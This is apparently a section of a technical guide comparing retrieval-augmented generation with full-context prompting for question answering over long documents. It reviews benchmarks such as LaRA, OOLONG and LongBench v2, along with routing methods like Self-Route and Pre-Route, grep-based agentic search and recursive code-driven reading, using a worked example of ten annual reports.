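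Weak retrieval made long context look better by comparison in several studies. Zhuowan Li and colleagues retrieved five chunks, which made up about 1% of an ∞Bench text. When they retrieved more than 50, RAG and the full text scored about the same. On the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o scored 41% with their RAG setup and 76% with as much of the text as fit in its window. With Laitenberger and colleagues' plain search, GPT-4o scored 76% on the same benchmark from just 1,500 tokens and 93% from 30,000, so the two RAG setups differed in more than the amount of text retrieved. The 76% for long context came from truncated input, because the texts were longer on average than GPT-4o's window.

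Answers known from training hide differences between the methods. If both methods get a share m of the questions right from memory, the gap a tester observes is

observed gap = (1 − m) × gap on the remaining questions

GPT-4o could answer 66% of the Natural Questions benchmark without being given any text. On the other 34%, providing the full text beat retrieval by 13.7 points. If both methods had also answered the first 66% correctly, the lead across all questions would have been only 4.7 points. Questions about a company's private files are more like the 34%, so public benchmarks may understate how much the choice of method matters for those files.

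Datasets stitched together from short passages distort the comparison in another way. In the four Wikipedia datasets that Li, Cao and colleagues used, the "document" is a set of relevant passages padded with unrelated ones. Someone has already done part of the search, and a strong model can ignore unrelated padding more easily than the similar passages in a set of annual reports. Giving the model the full text beat retrieval by 12.5 points on these four datasets combined (59.3% to 46.7%) and by 5 points on the other eight (55.0% to 50.1%). The stitched data therefore exaggerated the advantage of long context but didn't create it. With Xu and colleagues' weaker models, retrieval did better on the same kind of data.

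### Findings that have held as models changed

In nearly every test since mid-2024 where the text fit in the context window, strong models answered better with the whole text than with a few chunks from a single search. This was true of models from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and of stories, manuals, news and scientific papers. The advantage is much smaller when the search retrieves more text. On QuALITY, Laitenberger and colleagues found that the full text scored less than a point higher than retrieved passages arranged in document order. None of these studies compared a full collection with tens of thousands of well-chosen tokens on the strongest models of late 2026, so the size of the gap for those models is unknown.

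Retrieval has kept its advantage when much of the text doesn't fit in the model's window. GPT-3.5 did better with retrieval on ∞Bench in 2024, as did the models with windows of 200,000 tokens or less on novels in 2026. But retrieval with a single search has remained weak on questions that link several facts. The analyst's question about Corvane's debt links several facts, and the ten reports fit in a window of 1 million tokens, so these studies support putting all ten in the input if accuracy matters more than cost.

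Xu and colleagues concluded that retrieval helps regardless of context window size, but this has not held for stronger models. Even so, models using RAG still correctly answer some questions that they get wrong when given the full text. These made up 9% of the questions in Li, Cao and colleagues' test. A system that picked the better method for each question would have answered 66% correctly, compared with 56% using the full text alone.

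## Choosing the approach question by question

A working system has to choose between retrieval and long context for each question before anyone knows which answer is right. The best basis for that choice is the kind of evidence the question needs.

### Five kinds of question

The analyst's questions about the ten annual reports could be of five kinds.

| Evidence needed | Example | Main risk with RAG | Main risk with the full text |
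|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | How much debt does Corvane carry? | The search returns another company's debt | The model picks a similar figure from another report |
| Linked facts | How much debt does the owner of Aldermoor's largest supplier carry? | The search can't look for Corvane before anyone has named it | The model finds the facts but doesn't link them |
| A comparison | Did Aldermoor or Brackwell reduce its debt more last year? | The search finds only one side | The model compares figures for different years |
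| A count or summary | How many lawsuits do the ten reports describe? | Most of the evidence ranks below the cutoff | The model loses track of the total |
| Proof of absence | How much did Brackwell spend on advertising? (Its report doesn't give the figure.) | A missing chunk looks the same as a missing fact | The model offers a figure for something else |

A question's wording doesn't always show whether answering it takes one fact or several. "How much debt does Corvane carry?" takes one fact if the report states a total, but several if it only lists separate loans. "Which company has the most debt?" takes ten facts, although it sounds like a request for one.

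### Counting across a whole text

Suppose the reports describe 60 lawsuits, each in a different chunk. The model can find at most 20 of them with k = 20. It can find all 60 with k = 200, but only if the search ranks every one in the top 200. If the search has an independent 95% chance of finding each lawsuit, it has only about a 5% chance of finding all 60. On average it finds 57, and a reader would find that count as believable as 60.

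*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for questions of this kind. Its synthetic half, OOLONG-synth, is the classifying and counting test on which GPT-5.4 scored only 48% at 320,000 tokens. The entries are short texts with dates and user IDs, and the questions include which category is most common and whether one became more frequent after a certain date. Nearly every line affects the answer. A count that is off by n earns 0.75^n of a point, so an error of one earns 0.75 and an error of five earns 0.24. The 48% can therefore include partial credit for many counts that are close but wrong.

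The main difficulty is picking out the relevant entries and adding them up. Classifying them is easy. When Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct category beside every text, the scores of four models rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain was not consistently larger for longer documents.

Some models often failed to produce a total. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its output limit on 64% of the questions before giving an answer, and Gemini 3 Pro did so on 45%. GPT-5.2 often responded that the task was impossible and attempted 32% of the questions. It got 53% of those right, or about 17% of all the questions. The older GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 45% of those right, or about 37% of all the questions.

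The other half of the benchmark, OOLONG-real, uses transcripts of a Dungeons & Dragons show, averaging 55,000 tokens per episode. The questions ask about dice rolls and spells, which fans had counted by hand. Not every line matters for these questions, so retrieval has a better chance. Bertsch and colleagues let GPT-5 run keyword searches and code in up to five steps, a stronger method than a single top-k search. GPT-5 still scored 16 points lower this way than with the full transcript when the input was one episode, and 18 points lower when it was two.

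A program can avoid both problems by having a model classify each entry separately and totaling the results in ordinary code. For the lawsuits, it could extract every case from each report and then remove duplicates. This is harder when one event runs through many pages of conversation, as in the transcripts. Sandlund trained a small model to divide a document among copies of itself, each limited to 8,000 tokens. It scored 47% on OOLONG-synth at 320,000 tokens, about the same as GPT-5.4 with the full text, while random guessing scored 16%. It didn't score higher partly because errors in the pieces accumulate.

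### LaRA's results by task, model and length

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared RAG with the full text in *LaRA*, using 2,326 test cases and eleven models. The documents were novels, academic papers and company financial statements, each close to 32,000 or 128,000 tokens long, and all of them fit in the models' context windows. GPT-4o wrote most of the questions from human examples, and the researchers checked samples. They also replaced characters' names in the novels to keep models from answering from memory.

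The cases cover four tasks:

- **Location.** The answer is in one sentence or paragraph.
- **Reasoning.** The model has to infer or calculate something from the text.
- **Comparison.** The answer draws on two parts of the document.
- **Hallucination detection.** The document doesn't contain the answer, and the model should say so.

RAG supplied five chunks of 600 tokens, found using both keywords and embeddings. GPT-4o graded the answers. The table shows the full text's average lead over RAG in percentage points (negative where RAG did better) and GPT-4o's accuracy on the longer documents.

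| Task | Lead at 32,000 tokens | Lead at 128,000 tokens | GPT-4o, full text, 128,000 | GPT-4o, RAG, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.1 | −5.3 | 87.7% | 82.2% |
| Reasoning | 4.7 | −1.4 | 79.4% | 70.3% |
| Comparison | 15.2 | 14.3 | 64.7% | 40.8% |
| Hallucination detection | −10.4 | −22.4 | 56.3% | 67.3% |

RAG did worst on comparison questions at both lengths. Some described one side in detail and barely mentioned the other, so the search found only the first. Others were worded too abstractly to closely match any passage.

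Models were better at declining unanswerable questions with RAG in 21 of the 22 combinations of model and length. As on QASPER-MP, a model that receives no relevant passage tends to decline, whether the fact is missing from the document or only from the retrieved chunks. The result therefore doesn't show that models with RAG are better at recognizing what a document lacks.

The next table shows overall accuracy, which averages the four tasks equally.

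| Model | Full text, 32,000 | RAG, 32,000 | Full text, 128,000 | RAG, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 69.0% | 72.0% | 65.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.2% | 73.1% | 73.8% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.4% | 68.2% | 69.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.1% | 65.4% | 61.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77.8% | 70.0% | 65.1% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.7% | 69.2% | 53.7% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit | 69.6% | 67.1% | 52.5% | 60.7% |
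| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.0% | 62.6% | 48.9% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6% | 60.6% | 55.1% | 55.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.5% | 52.7% | 42.9% | 49.4% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 37.1% | 58.4% | 15.2% | 53.3% |

Averaged over all eleven models, the full text scored 2.4 points higher than RAG at 32,000 tokens, and RAG scored 3.7 points higher at 128,000. RAG's lead at 128,000 tokens is largely due to Mistral Nemo, which could hardly use a long input at all. Without that model, the methods are 0.2 points apart.

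The result also depends on the equal weighting of tasks, which makes unanswerable questions a quarter of the score. On the three answerable tasks, using the full text scored an average of 2.6 points higher than RAG at 128,000 tokens, even with Mistral Nemo included. If those three tasks are equally common, RAG scores higher for the average model once about 10% of questions are unanswerable. For GPT-4o the threshold is about 54%, so with a strong model, RAG would be more accurate only on a very unusual set of questions.

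The gap between the methods was smaller on novels than on papers and financial statements, where the full text had a clear advantage with the stronger models. Li, Zhang and colleagues also tried more chunks with two Qwen models. The 72-billion-parameter model kept improving up to 30 chunks, while the 7-billion-parameter model peaked earlier. The results with five chunks therefore understate what RAG can do with a capable model. All eleven models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle 128,000 tokens much better.

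### Trying retrieval first

Routing means choosing a method for each question automatically. Self-Route, the method that *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* introduced, works in two steps:

1. The system retrieves five 300-word chunks and tells the model to answer from them, or to write "unanswerable" if they don't contain enough information.
2. If the model answers, the system keeps that answer. If the model writes "unanswerable", the system sends the full text and uses the new answer.

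The table shows average results on the paper's nine datasets, where the full text had beaten RAG with all three models.

| Model | Self-Route score | Difference from full text | Answered from chunks | Tokens used, relative to full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.4 | −3.3 | 77% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9 | +0.2 | 57% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3 | +3.2 | 74% | 39% |

GPT-4o declined to answer from the retrieved chunks more often than Gemini did. This used more tokens but preserved GPT-4o's accuracy. On the long multiple-choice texts from ∞Bench, Gemini answered 62% of questions from the chunks and scored 8.7 points lower than it did with the full text.

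GPT-3.5's gain is partly suspect. On MuSiQue it scored 34.4 with Self-Route, 17.9 with the full text and 16.4 with RAG. Even choosing perfectly between the full-text and RAG answers for each question couldn't have scored more than 34.3, the sum of their scores, so something else, perhaps the prompt, must have differed between the runs.

Retrieving more chunks increases the tokens used in Self-Route's first step but makes the second step necessary less often. In a test on seven of the datasets, Self-Route used the fewest tokens with five chunks. With 50, it used 3% more than sending the full text every time, because many of the documents were short.

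To estimate the analyst's savings, suppose 23 of 100 questions need the second step, as with Gemini. At the GPT-6.2 Sol prices used earlier, input costs $0.012 for each RAG attempt and $1.20 for each uncached reading of the ten reports.

- Reading everything for all 100 questions costs $120.
- Self-Route costs 100 × $0.012 + 23 × $1.20 = $28.80, a saving of 76%.

Caching makes Self-Route's saving smaller and less certain. If the reports stay in the cache, reading everything costs $7.44 for 100 questions and Self-Route costs $4.02. But Self-Route reads the full reports less often, which gives the cache more time to expire. With one question every ten minutes, reading everything keeps a 30-minute cache from expiring. Under Self-Route, full readings are about 43 minutes apart on average, and nearly half would happen after the cache had expired. Self-Route would then cost about $18, more than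 twice as much as reading everything.

### Deciding before the search

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Route Before Retrieve*, propose a method called Pre-Route, which chooses before any search takes place. A language model acting as a router receives the question, the document's title, type, length and opening lines, and details of the search system and the answering model. Its instructions lead it through six steps:

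1. Identify the kind of task and document.
2. Judge whether the evidence is likely to be in one place or scattered.
3. Check whether the document fits in the context window.
4. Judge whether a search is likely to find the evidence.
5. Consider how well the answering model handles long inputs.
6. Weigh the likely benefit of the full text against its cost.

For the analyst's lawsuit count, a router could choose the full text at the second step, since lawsuits may appear in any report.

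The researchers also trained a small router with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained it on the written reasoning of two large models, keeping only the examples that led to the right choice. They defined the right choice as the full text when it gave a better answer, and RAG otherwise. The small router costs about $0.00016 per decision, compared with $0.028 for reading 100,000 tokens. The researchers also compare it with Self-Route's first step, which costs $0.00076, but that step usually produces the final answer too, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Pre-Route saves money mainly when it sends fewer questions to the full text.

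The table shows results with the large Qwen3-235B as the router. LaRA scores run from 0 to 4, and LongBench v2 scores are the share of correct answers. The percentages in brackets are the share of questions sent to the full text.

| Test and answering model | Always full text | Always RAG | Self-Route | Pre-Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaRA, Qwen3-235B | 3.46 | 3.32 | 3.39 (41%) | 3.47 (29%) |
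| LaRA, DeepSeek-R1 | 3.44 | 3.38 | 3.36 (31%) | 3.47 (27%) |
| LaRA, Qwen-Max | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.28 (37%) | 3.31 (23%) |
| LongBench v2, Qwen3-235B | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 (57%) | 0.49 (39%) |
| LongBench v2, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.54 (35%) | 0.55 (40%) |
| LongBench v2, Qwen-Max | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.46 (50%) | 0.47 (39%) |

Pre-Route beat Self-Route in every row and used the full text less often in all but one. LongBench v2 is the fairer test, because Chen and colleagues finalised the router's instructions using part of LaRA. On LongBench v2, Pre-Route leads by one to three points, or about 5 to 15 of 503 questions.

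The router doesn't need a carefully catalogued collection. When it was given only the document's length and opening lines, the LaRA score for DeepSeek-R1 fell from 3.47 to 3.42, still above Self-Route's 3.36. But Pre-Route can't detect a failed search. If it sends a simple question about Corvane's debt to RAG and the search returns Brackwell's debt instead, nothing triggers a second attempt.

### Noticing that evidence is missing

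Self-Route has a trigger, but it depends on the model detecting that its evidence is incomplete. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied how often models detect this. The paper calls a set of passages sufficient if it supports a plausible, definite answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so an out-of-date report can be sufficient and still mislead.

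When the passages lacked the information needed to answer a question, the larger models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, often gave wrong answers instead of declining. Models seemed more likely to answer when given any passages at all. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without passages and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's share fell from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop is appropriate, because the passages did answer many of the questions.

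Declining to answer whenever the passages are insufficient would also discard correct answers. Models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient passages. Joren and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge from training, though lucky guesses on yes/no questions also contributed.

A separate check of whether the passages are sufficient can work better than the answering model's own judgement. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given only the question and the passages, agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 cases. Joren and colleagues used a cheaper checker, together with the answering model's stated confidence, to decide which answers to withhold. This raised accuracy on the remaining answers by 2 to 10 points in the better cases, but it didn't help a smaller model, Gemma 27B, on MuSiQue.

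Chen and colleagues' later test suggests that the problem persisted in models from 2025. They measured how often Self-Route made the right choice on LaRA, using the definition of "right" from their own router's training. Self-Route scored between 0.42 and 0.57 across 12 settings, while always choosing RAG scored between 0.60 and 0.82. These scores count both unnecessary full readings and missed omissions as errors, so they don't measure only how well the models detect omissions.

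Self-Route did worst on unanswerable questions, scoring 0.22 compared with 0.75 for Pre-Route. Its design helps explain this, because Self-Route treats a reply of "unanswerable" as a failed search and sends the model the full text, even when that reply is correct. This uses more tokens and gives the model another chance to make up an answer.

The earlier invented figures show how much undetected omissions matter. RAG finds all the evidence for 75% of the analyst's questions and answers 95% of those correctly, and the model answers 80% correctly with the full text. Let D be the share of omissions that the model notices. If it never asks for the full text unnecessarily and always fails when it overlooks an omission, then

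P(correct) = 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × D × 0.80

| Omissions noticed (D) | Full readings per 100 questions | Correct answers per 100 | Input cost, uncached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25 | 91 | $31.20 |
| 80% | 20 | 87 | $25.20 |
| 50% | 12.5 | 81 | $16.20 |
| 20% | 5 | 75 | $7.20 |
| 0% | 0 | 71 | $1.20 |

Always using the full text gets 80 questions right. Routing does better only if the model notices more than 44% of the cases where the retrieved passages lack needed evidence. If the model also requests the full text for a fifth of the questions whose evidence was complete, that threshold rises to 55%. Missing more of these cases lowers the cost, because the model requests the full text less often, so a developer who tracks only cost could mistake worse detection for greater efficiency.

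A separate checker that was right 93% of the time in both directions would bring accuracy to about 89%. The model's knowledge from training would also reduce the loss, though probably not for questions about a company's private files.

Checking the retrieved passages isn't a reliable way to tell whether a count is complete. Twenty chunks describing 20 lawsuits can look like the full set even when the search missed another 40. A developer can handle such questions with a fixed rule that sends any request for a total, a full list or a summary to the full text or to a program that works through every report. For questions about whether something is absent, the system should search more widely if the retrieved passages don't mention it, and accept "not found" as the answer once it has checked the full text.

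## Letting the model search and read for itself

A routing system searches once and then decides whether to fall back on the full text. Alternatively, the model can run the searches itself and decide after each result what to look for next. Developers call this agentic search, which *Project Greenhouse* (2026) defines as a model using search tools in a loop. The model typically splits a question into parts, checks the results for each part to see what is missing, and searches again with new wording.

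### The search loop

Belcak and colleagues built a simple version that stores each document as a text file and gives the model the question, the file names and a command line. The main search tool is grep, a standard command that prints every line containing a given pattern. A second command prints up to 8,000 characters (roughly 2,000 tokens) of a file at a time. Grep scans the whole file, but only the matching lines enter the model's input.

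The conversation grows with every step, so the program also limits its length. In the strictest setting, once the conversation reaches 12,000 tokens, the program prompts the model to write a recap containing its best answer so far, the evidence with its exact location, what failed and what remains. It then starts a new conversation with only the instructions, the question and the recap. This step, called compaction, keeps every conversation below 16,000 tokens. The median question in the long-document tests needed at most one compaction.

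Answering the question about the debt of the owner of Aldermoor's largest supplier takes more than one search. A model could search Aldermoor's report for "supplier" and find Brackwell, then search for Brackwell's owner and find Corvane, and then look up Corvane's debt.

The model can also reword a search that fails and try again. In the earlier example, where each of three facts had an 80% chance of being found, one search found all three 51% of the time. If a second wording has the same chance of finding each missed fact, the model finds each one 96% of the time and all three 88% of the time. The real gain is probably smaller, since a passage that is hard to find with one wording is often hard to find with another.

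Reading in small windows also reduces the dilution of attention. In the one-layer attention formula used earlier, a token with a score of 10 gets 58% of the attention weight among 16,000 irrelevant tokens, but only 7% among 300,000.

### A recorded run

One of Belcak and colleagues' recorded runs answers a question from AA-LCR, the test of reasoning over real documents. The question asks for industries ranked by consumer-related infringements over three decades, leaving out broadcasting. The four documents total about 404,000 characters, or roughly 100,000 tokens. The published record leaves out some steps, but these are the main ones:

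1. The model searches one report for several phrases at once, including "consumer infringements", "infringement notices" and "Broadcasting".
2. Line 259 mentions 12 infringement notices and undertakings but doesn't name the industry. Line 267 says that a single broadcasting firm received 10 contraventions.
3. The model reads lines 245 to 272 of the report's 657 lines. The text after line 259 shows that the 12 cases were in the airline industry. The same passage gives 4 for accommodation.
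4. In the same step, the model searches the whole report for similar sentences, such as any with "received", a number and "contraventions".

A chunk boundary after line 259 would have separated the number from its industry. The model avoided this problem by choosing what to read after locating the number. It also used the report's own phrasing to search for figures on other industries.

### Results with a 16,000-token limit

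Belcak and colleagues compared this method with what they describe as giving the model the full input. The table shows scores out of 100 and the approximate number of tokens the model wrote per question, calculated from rounded totals.

| Test and model | Score, full input | Score, selective reading | Tokens written, full input | Tokens written, selective reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2, Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 4,400 | 4,200 |
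| LongBench v2, GPT 5.6 Sol | 70.8 | 72.6 | 2,400 | 3,200 |
| LOONG, Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1 | 79.3 | 190 | 4,200 |
| LOONG, GPT 5.6 Sol | 79.3 | 82.7 | 60 | 8,600 |
| AA-LCR, Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.0 | 84.0 | under 500 | 3,000 |
| AA-LCR, GPT 5.6 Sol | 82.0 | 83.0 | under 500 | 3,000 |

They conclude that long contexts aren't necessary for "long-context" tasks, though they accept that some tasks may still benefit from them.

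The last two columns suggest that much of the improvement may come from extra reasoning, since models usually do better on hard questions when they can reason before answering. On LOONG, GPT 5.6 Sol wrote about 60 tokens per question with the full input, barely enough for an answer, but about 8,600 when it searched for itself. On LongBench v2, where the models wrote similar amounts with both methods, Opus got two fewer questions right out of 503 when searching, and GPT got nine more.

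The LongBench v2 baseline may not have received the full documents. GPT's baseline run processed 9.1 million uncached input tokens. When Bai and colleagues ran the same benchmark, at least 108 of its questions had inputs too long for a 128,000-token window, and those inputs alone come to at least 13.8 million tokens. Unless the server had already cached much of that text, the baseline can't have included it all. Its total input, 56 million tokens, was also close to the 59 million of the selective-reading run. The baseline may have been the same search program without compaction. In that case, the result shows that compaction did little harm, but it doesn't measure how well the model answers when it reads the full text.

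### Inputs longer than the window

Belcak and colleagues don't explain how the baseline handled inputs longer than the context window. This matters most for RULER, the set of planted-fact and word-counting tasks, which they ran at 256,000 and 500,000 tokens. Both lengths exceed Opus 4.5's 200,000-token window, so its "full input" can't have been complete. Opus 4.5's average recall, the share of required answers it gave, was 62.5% in the baseline and 95.7% with selective reading.

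GPT 5.6 Sol has a window of 1.05 million tokens, but its baseline recall was only 65.5%. In Sandlund's test, the older GPT-5.4 scored 95% on RULER with documents of 320,000 tokens. GPT 5.6 Sol could have scored low because the text was cut to a shorter limit or because the model didn't reason before answering, so its score is weak evidence that it couldn't use the full text.

The scores for selective reading are still impressive. Opus answered 84% of AA-LCR questions correctly with no more than 16,000 of about 100,000 tokens in view at once. Belcak and colleagues also found that conversations did not get much longer as documents grew, which suggests most of these questions depend on a small part of the text.

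Reading the full text worked better than repeated search in the earlier tests on novels that fitted in the window and on Dungeons & Dragons transcripts. The test on novels allowed only eight searches and the one on transcripts only five steps, so neither shows how well an agent could do with a higher limit. Selective reading is clearly a strong method, but no fair comparison has shown that it is generally more accurate than reading the full text.

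### Running code over the document

Grep can find lines that contain a word, but it can't tell whether a paragraph describes a lawsuit. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) address this in *Recursive Language Models* by letting code call a language model. They store the document as a variable in a Python session. The main model receives only the document's length, its opening and instructions for reaching the rest. It writes code that searches and slices the text and can send each slice to a second model. The results stay in variables, so they don't fill the main model's context window.

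For the lawsuit count, the main model could therefore write a program that checks every section, including those without an expected keyword.

The table shows scores with GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5 mini as the second model. BrowseComp-Plus consists of hard research questions about a fixed set of web pages. OOLONG is the classifying and counting test, and in OOLONG-Pairs the model must list every pair of entries that meets a condition.

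| Test | Input tokens | GPT-5 alone | Code only | Code and second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA (software projects) | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, 1,000 pages | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| OOLONG | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the inputs were far longer than its window of 272,000 tokens, and some CodeQA inputs didn't fit either. The OOLONG inputs did fit. On the standard version of OOLONG, code without a second model did worse than GPT-5 alone because the program had to guess each entry's category from keywords. Adding the second model raised the score by 20 points, to 12 points above GPT-5 alone, but that lead is uncertain because there were only 50 questions. The gap on OOLONG-Pairs is far too large to be chance, even with 20 questions.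 Code can check thousands of pairs and assemble a long answer that a model would struggle to write out directly.

This method can be expensive and slow. The average cost of an OOLONG question rose from $0.14 to $0.43. Across the tests, the median run cost less than asking GPT-5 directly, but a few very long runs made the average cost higher. When Qwen3-Coder was the main model, it made thousands of calls for basic tasks, so Zhang and colleagues had to add a warning to the instructions. Their program also ran the calls one after another, although calls on separate slices could run at the same time.

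### Training a model to delegate

Sandlund's small model, which matched GPT-5.4 on long OOLONG documents, works without code. It has one tool that reads a range of tokens and another that starts a fresh copy of the model with a written task.

To count items, each copy of the model splits its part of the document in half and gives the halves to two new copies, until the parts are short enough to read. The copies then pass their totals back up to be added together. When order matters, as in tracking a variable, each copy reads the next part, updates its notes and hands the rest to a new copy. A copy reads past the end of its part if the last entry would otherwise be cut off.

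Models without this training used the tools badly. Some tried to read the whole document in one context, even when it didn't fit, or passed the exact question they had received to a copy. Claude Opus 4.6 divided documents more sensibly, but it started so many copies that it used more than $300 of credit on a 100-question test, and it still overcounted.

The trained model found every planted sentence in documents of up to 320,000 tokens. But on RULER's task of finding the most common words, its score fell from 100% at 10,000 tokens to 18% at 320,000. Sandlund attributes this drop to information lost when the model combined results from different parts of the document. For example, a copy of the model that reports only the most frequent words in its own part can leave out a word that is among the most frequent overall. There were only five questions of this type at each length, but the score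 fell with every increase in length.

### Keyword or embedding search

An agent can use embedding search instead of grep, or use both. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 116 questions about long chat histories. It tested five models in four agent programs, which supply the instructions and run the searches. The programs either showed the search results to the model directly or saved them in a file for it to open. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the ten combinations.

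| Model and program | Keyword, shown | Keyword, file | Embedding, shown | Embedding, file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Chronos | 93.1 | 80.2 | 83.6 | 81.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 76.7 | 68.1 | 75.0 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 93.1 | 55.2 | 75.9 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 81.9 | 81.0 | 75.0 | 82.8 |

Keyword search won all ten comparisons when the agent program showed the results directly, but only five when it saved them in a file. The program mattered as much as the search method. With the same keyword search, Opus scored 93.1% in Chronos and 76.7% in Claude Code.

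Keyword search won every comparison in the paper's first experiment, but the second experiment casts doubt on that result. One of its conditions also used the full chat histories and showed search results directly, yet embedding search won five of the nine comparisons. Opus with keyword search in Claude Code scored 94.0% this time, 17 points higher than in the first experiment. Chronos also gave the model 15 embedding-search results before it began, even in the keyword runs. The study therefore doesn't establish that either method is better in general.

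Keyword search has a clearer advantage in financial tables, where many figures look alike. In *Beyond Top-K*, Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on 51 questions about a 780-page report on an Indian state's finances. Table rows made up 87% of the report's lines. Each figure was in either lakh (hundreds of thousands) or crore (tens of millions), and the heading that gave the unit was typically 13 lines above. An agent can read upwards from a figure to find its unit, but a retrieved chunk may not include the heading.

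| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Agent with keyword search and reading | 58.8% |
| One keyword search (BM25) | 51.0% |
| One embedding search, best settings | 35.3% |
| Agent with embedding search | 27.5% |

The agent with keyword search did far better than the one with embedding search, although both could search repeatedly. But the keyword agent did not clearly beat a single keyword search, which cost about a third as much. The agent correctly answered 13 questions that the single search got wrong, and the single search correctly answered 9 that the agent got wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the benefit seems to have come from matching words and numbers exactly. Tamang and colleagues disclose that they added questions partway through, in areas where they knew chunk-based search was weak.

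A search can miss a number that is formatted differently in the document. The report prints 48,964.89 with a comma, but a model may search for 48964.89. Plain grep would find nothing, while Tamang and colleagues' search tool ignores such differences.

Direct access to files can help even when embedding search has already found the right documents. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity: Rethinking Retrieval for Agentic Search via Direct Corpus Interaction*, Zhuofeng Li, Haoxiang Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6's embedding search with command-line tools. Its accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 69% to 80%, and the cost fell from $1,440 to $1,016. Most of the gain came after the model found documents, when it used precise searches and checks to examine them more closely.

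Grep gets slower as a collection grows, because each broad search scans every file. In a test with a million documents, 33 of 100 runs ran out of time and accuracy was 60% (Zhuang, Ni and colleagues, *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search*, 2026). Accuracy was 81% when BM25 first picked a smaller set of documents for the agent to explore, but that version also used a stronger model. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) instead uses embeddings to rank the files so that keyword search scans the most promising ones first. Grep can search ten annual reports almost instantly, so the analyst would need embeddings only for passages with unexpected wording.

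### Where the method fails

Keyword search finds nothing if the model can't guess a word in the passage. To learn which character can't eat Brandade, the model has to know that it is a fish dish and try "vegan" or "vegetarian". A strong model may manage this, but sometimes nothing in the question hints at the right word. Very specific searches often fail too. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Inspect, Fetch*, let agents combine several required terms, dates and excluded words in one search. Between 37% and 54% of searches matched no page, so the system returned partial matches. An embedding search is another reasonable fallback.

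A model still has to read the whole text to answer questions that depend on every line. Searching the ten reports for "lawsuit", "litigation" and "claim" would miss a case described only as "proceedings", and nothing in the results would show that it was missing.

An agent can also stop too early. If Corvane's report gives its debt on page 12 and corrects the figure on page 140, a model that finds page 12 has no obvious reason to keep searching. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues gave two models the same embedding search tool for business documents. Claude Opus 4.5 searched 9.2 times per question on average, and gpt-oss-120b searched 2.4 times. Opus also ranked the relevant documents somewhat better, which the researchers suggest may be partly because it explored more. A developer can require another search for corrections or conflicting figures before the model answers, but the extra search takes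 time.

Agents are much slower than a single search because each step has to wait for the one before it. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues' agents took 107 seconds per question on average, compared with 0.67 seconds for one embedding search without a language model. They also processed 764,000 input tokens per question, more than twice the length of the analyst's entire collection. The total can be large even when the model has little text in view at once, because it processes the conversation again at every step. Caching makes most of that repeated text cheaper.

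Weaker models have more trouble working within a short limit. Belcak and colleagues tested five models that can run on a desktop computer on real software problems. With a 16,000-token limit, four of them solved 4 to 13 percentage points fewer problems than with no limit. The fifth, Qwen 3 Coder Next, fell from 53.0% to 3.6%, mostly because its long outputs left little room for progress between compactions. Training may help, and *GrepSeek* (2026) trains a small model to search files. Raising the limit is simpler, and with 48,000 tokens Qwen 3 Coder Next solved 49.2% of the problems.

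## Testing both approaches on your own documents

A test on the actual reports is a much better guide than published comparisons to whether the analyst should use RAG or long-context prompting. At GPT-6.2 Sol's prices, the input for 200 test questions costs about $2.40 with 20 retrieved chunks per question, or about $13 with all ten reports if they stay in the cache throughout. The main expense is the time people spend writing and checking the reference answers.

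### Questions, answers and evidence

The best test questions are ones that users have already asked, in their own words. Questions written by a language model are a weaker substitute. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) generated questions about hospital patients from the patients' earlier notes and had physicians review them. The reviewers judged 84% of the questions clinically relevant but only 73% naturally phrased. The first drafts were often more detailed than anything a clinician would ask. The extra detail could favour retrieval by giving the search more to match.

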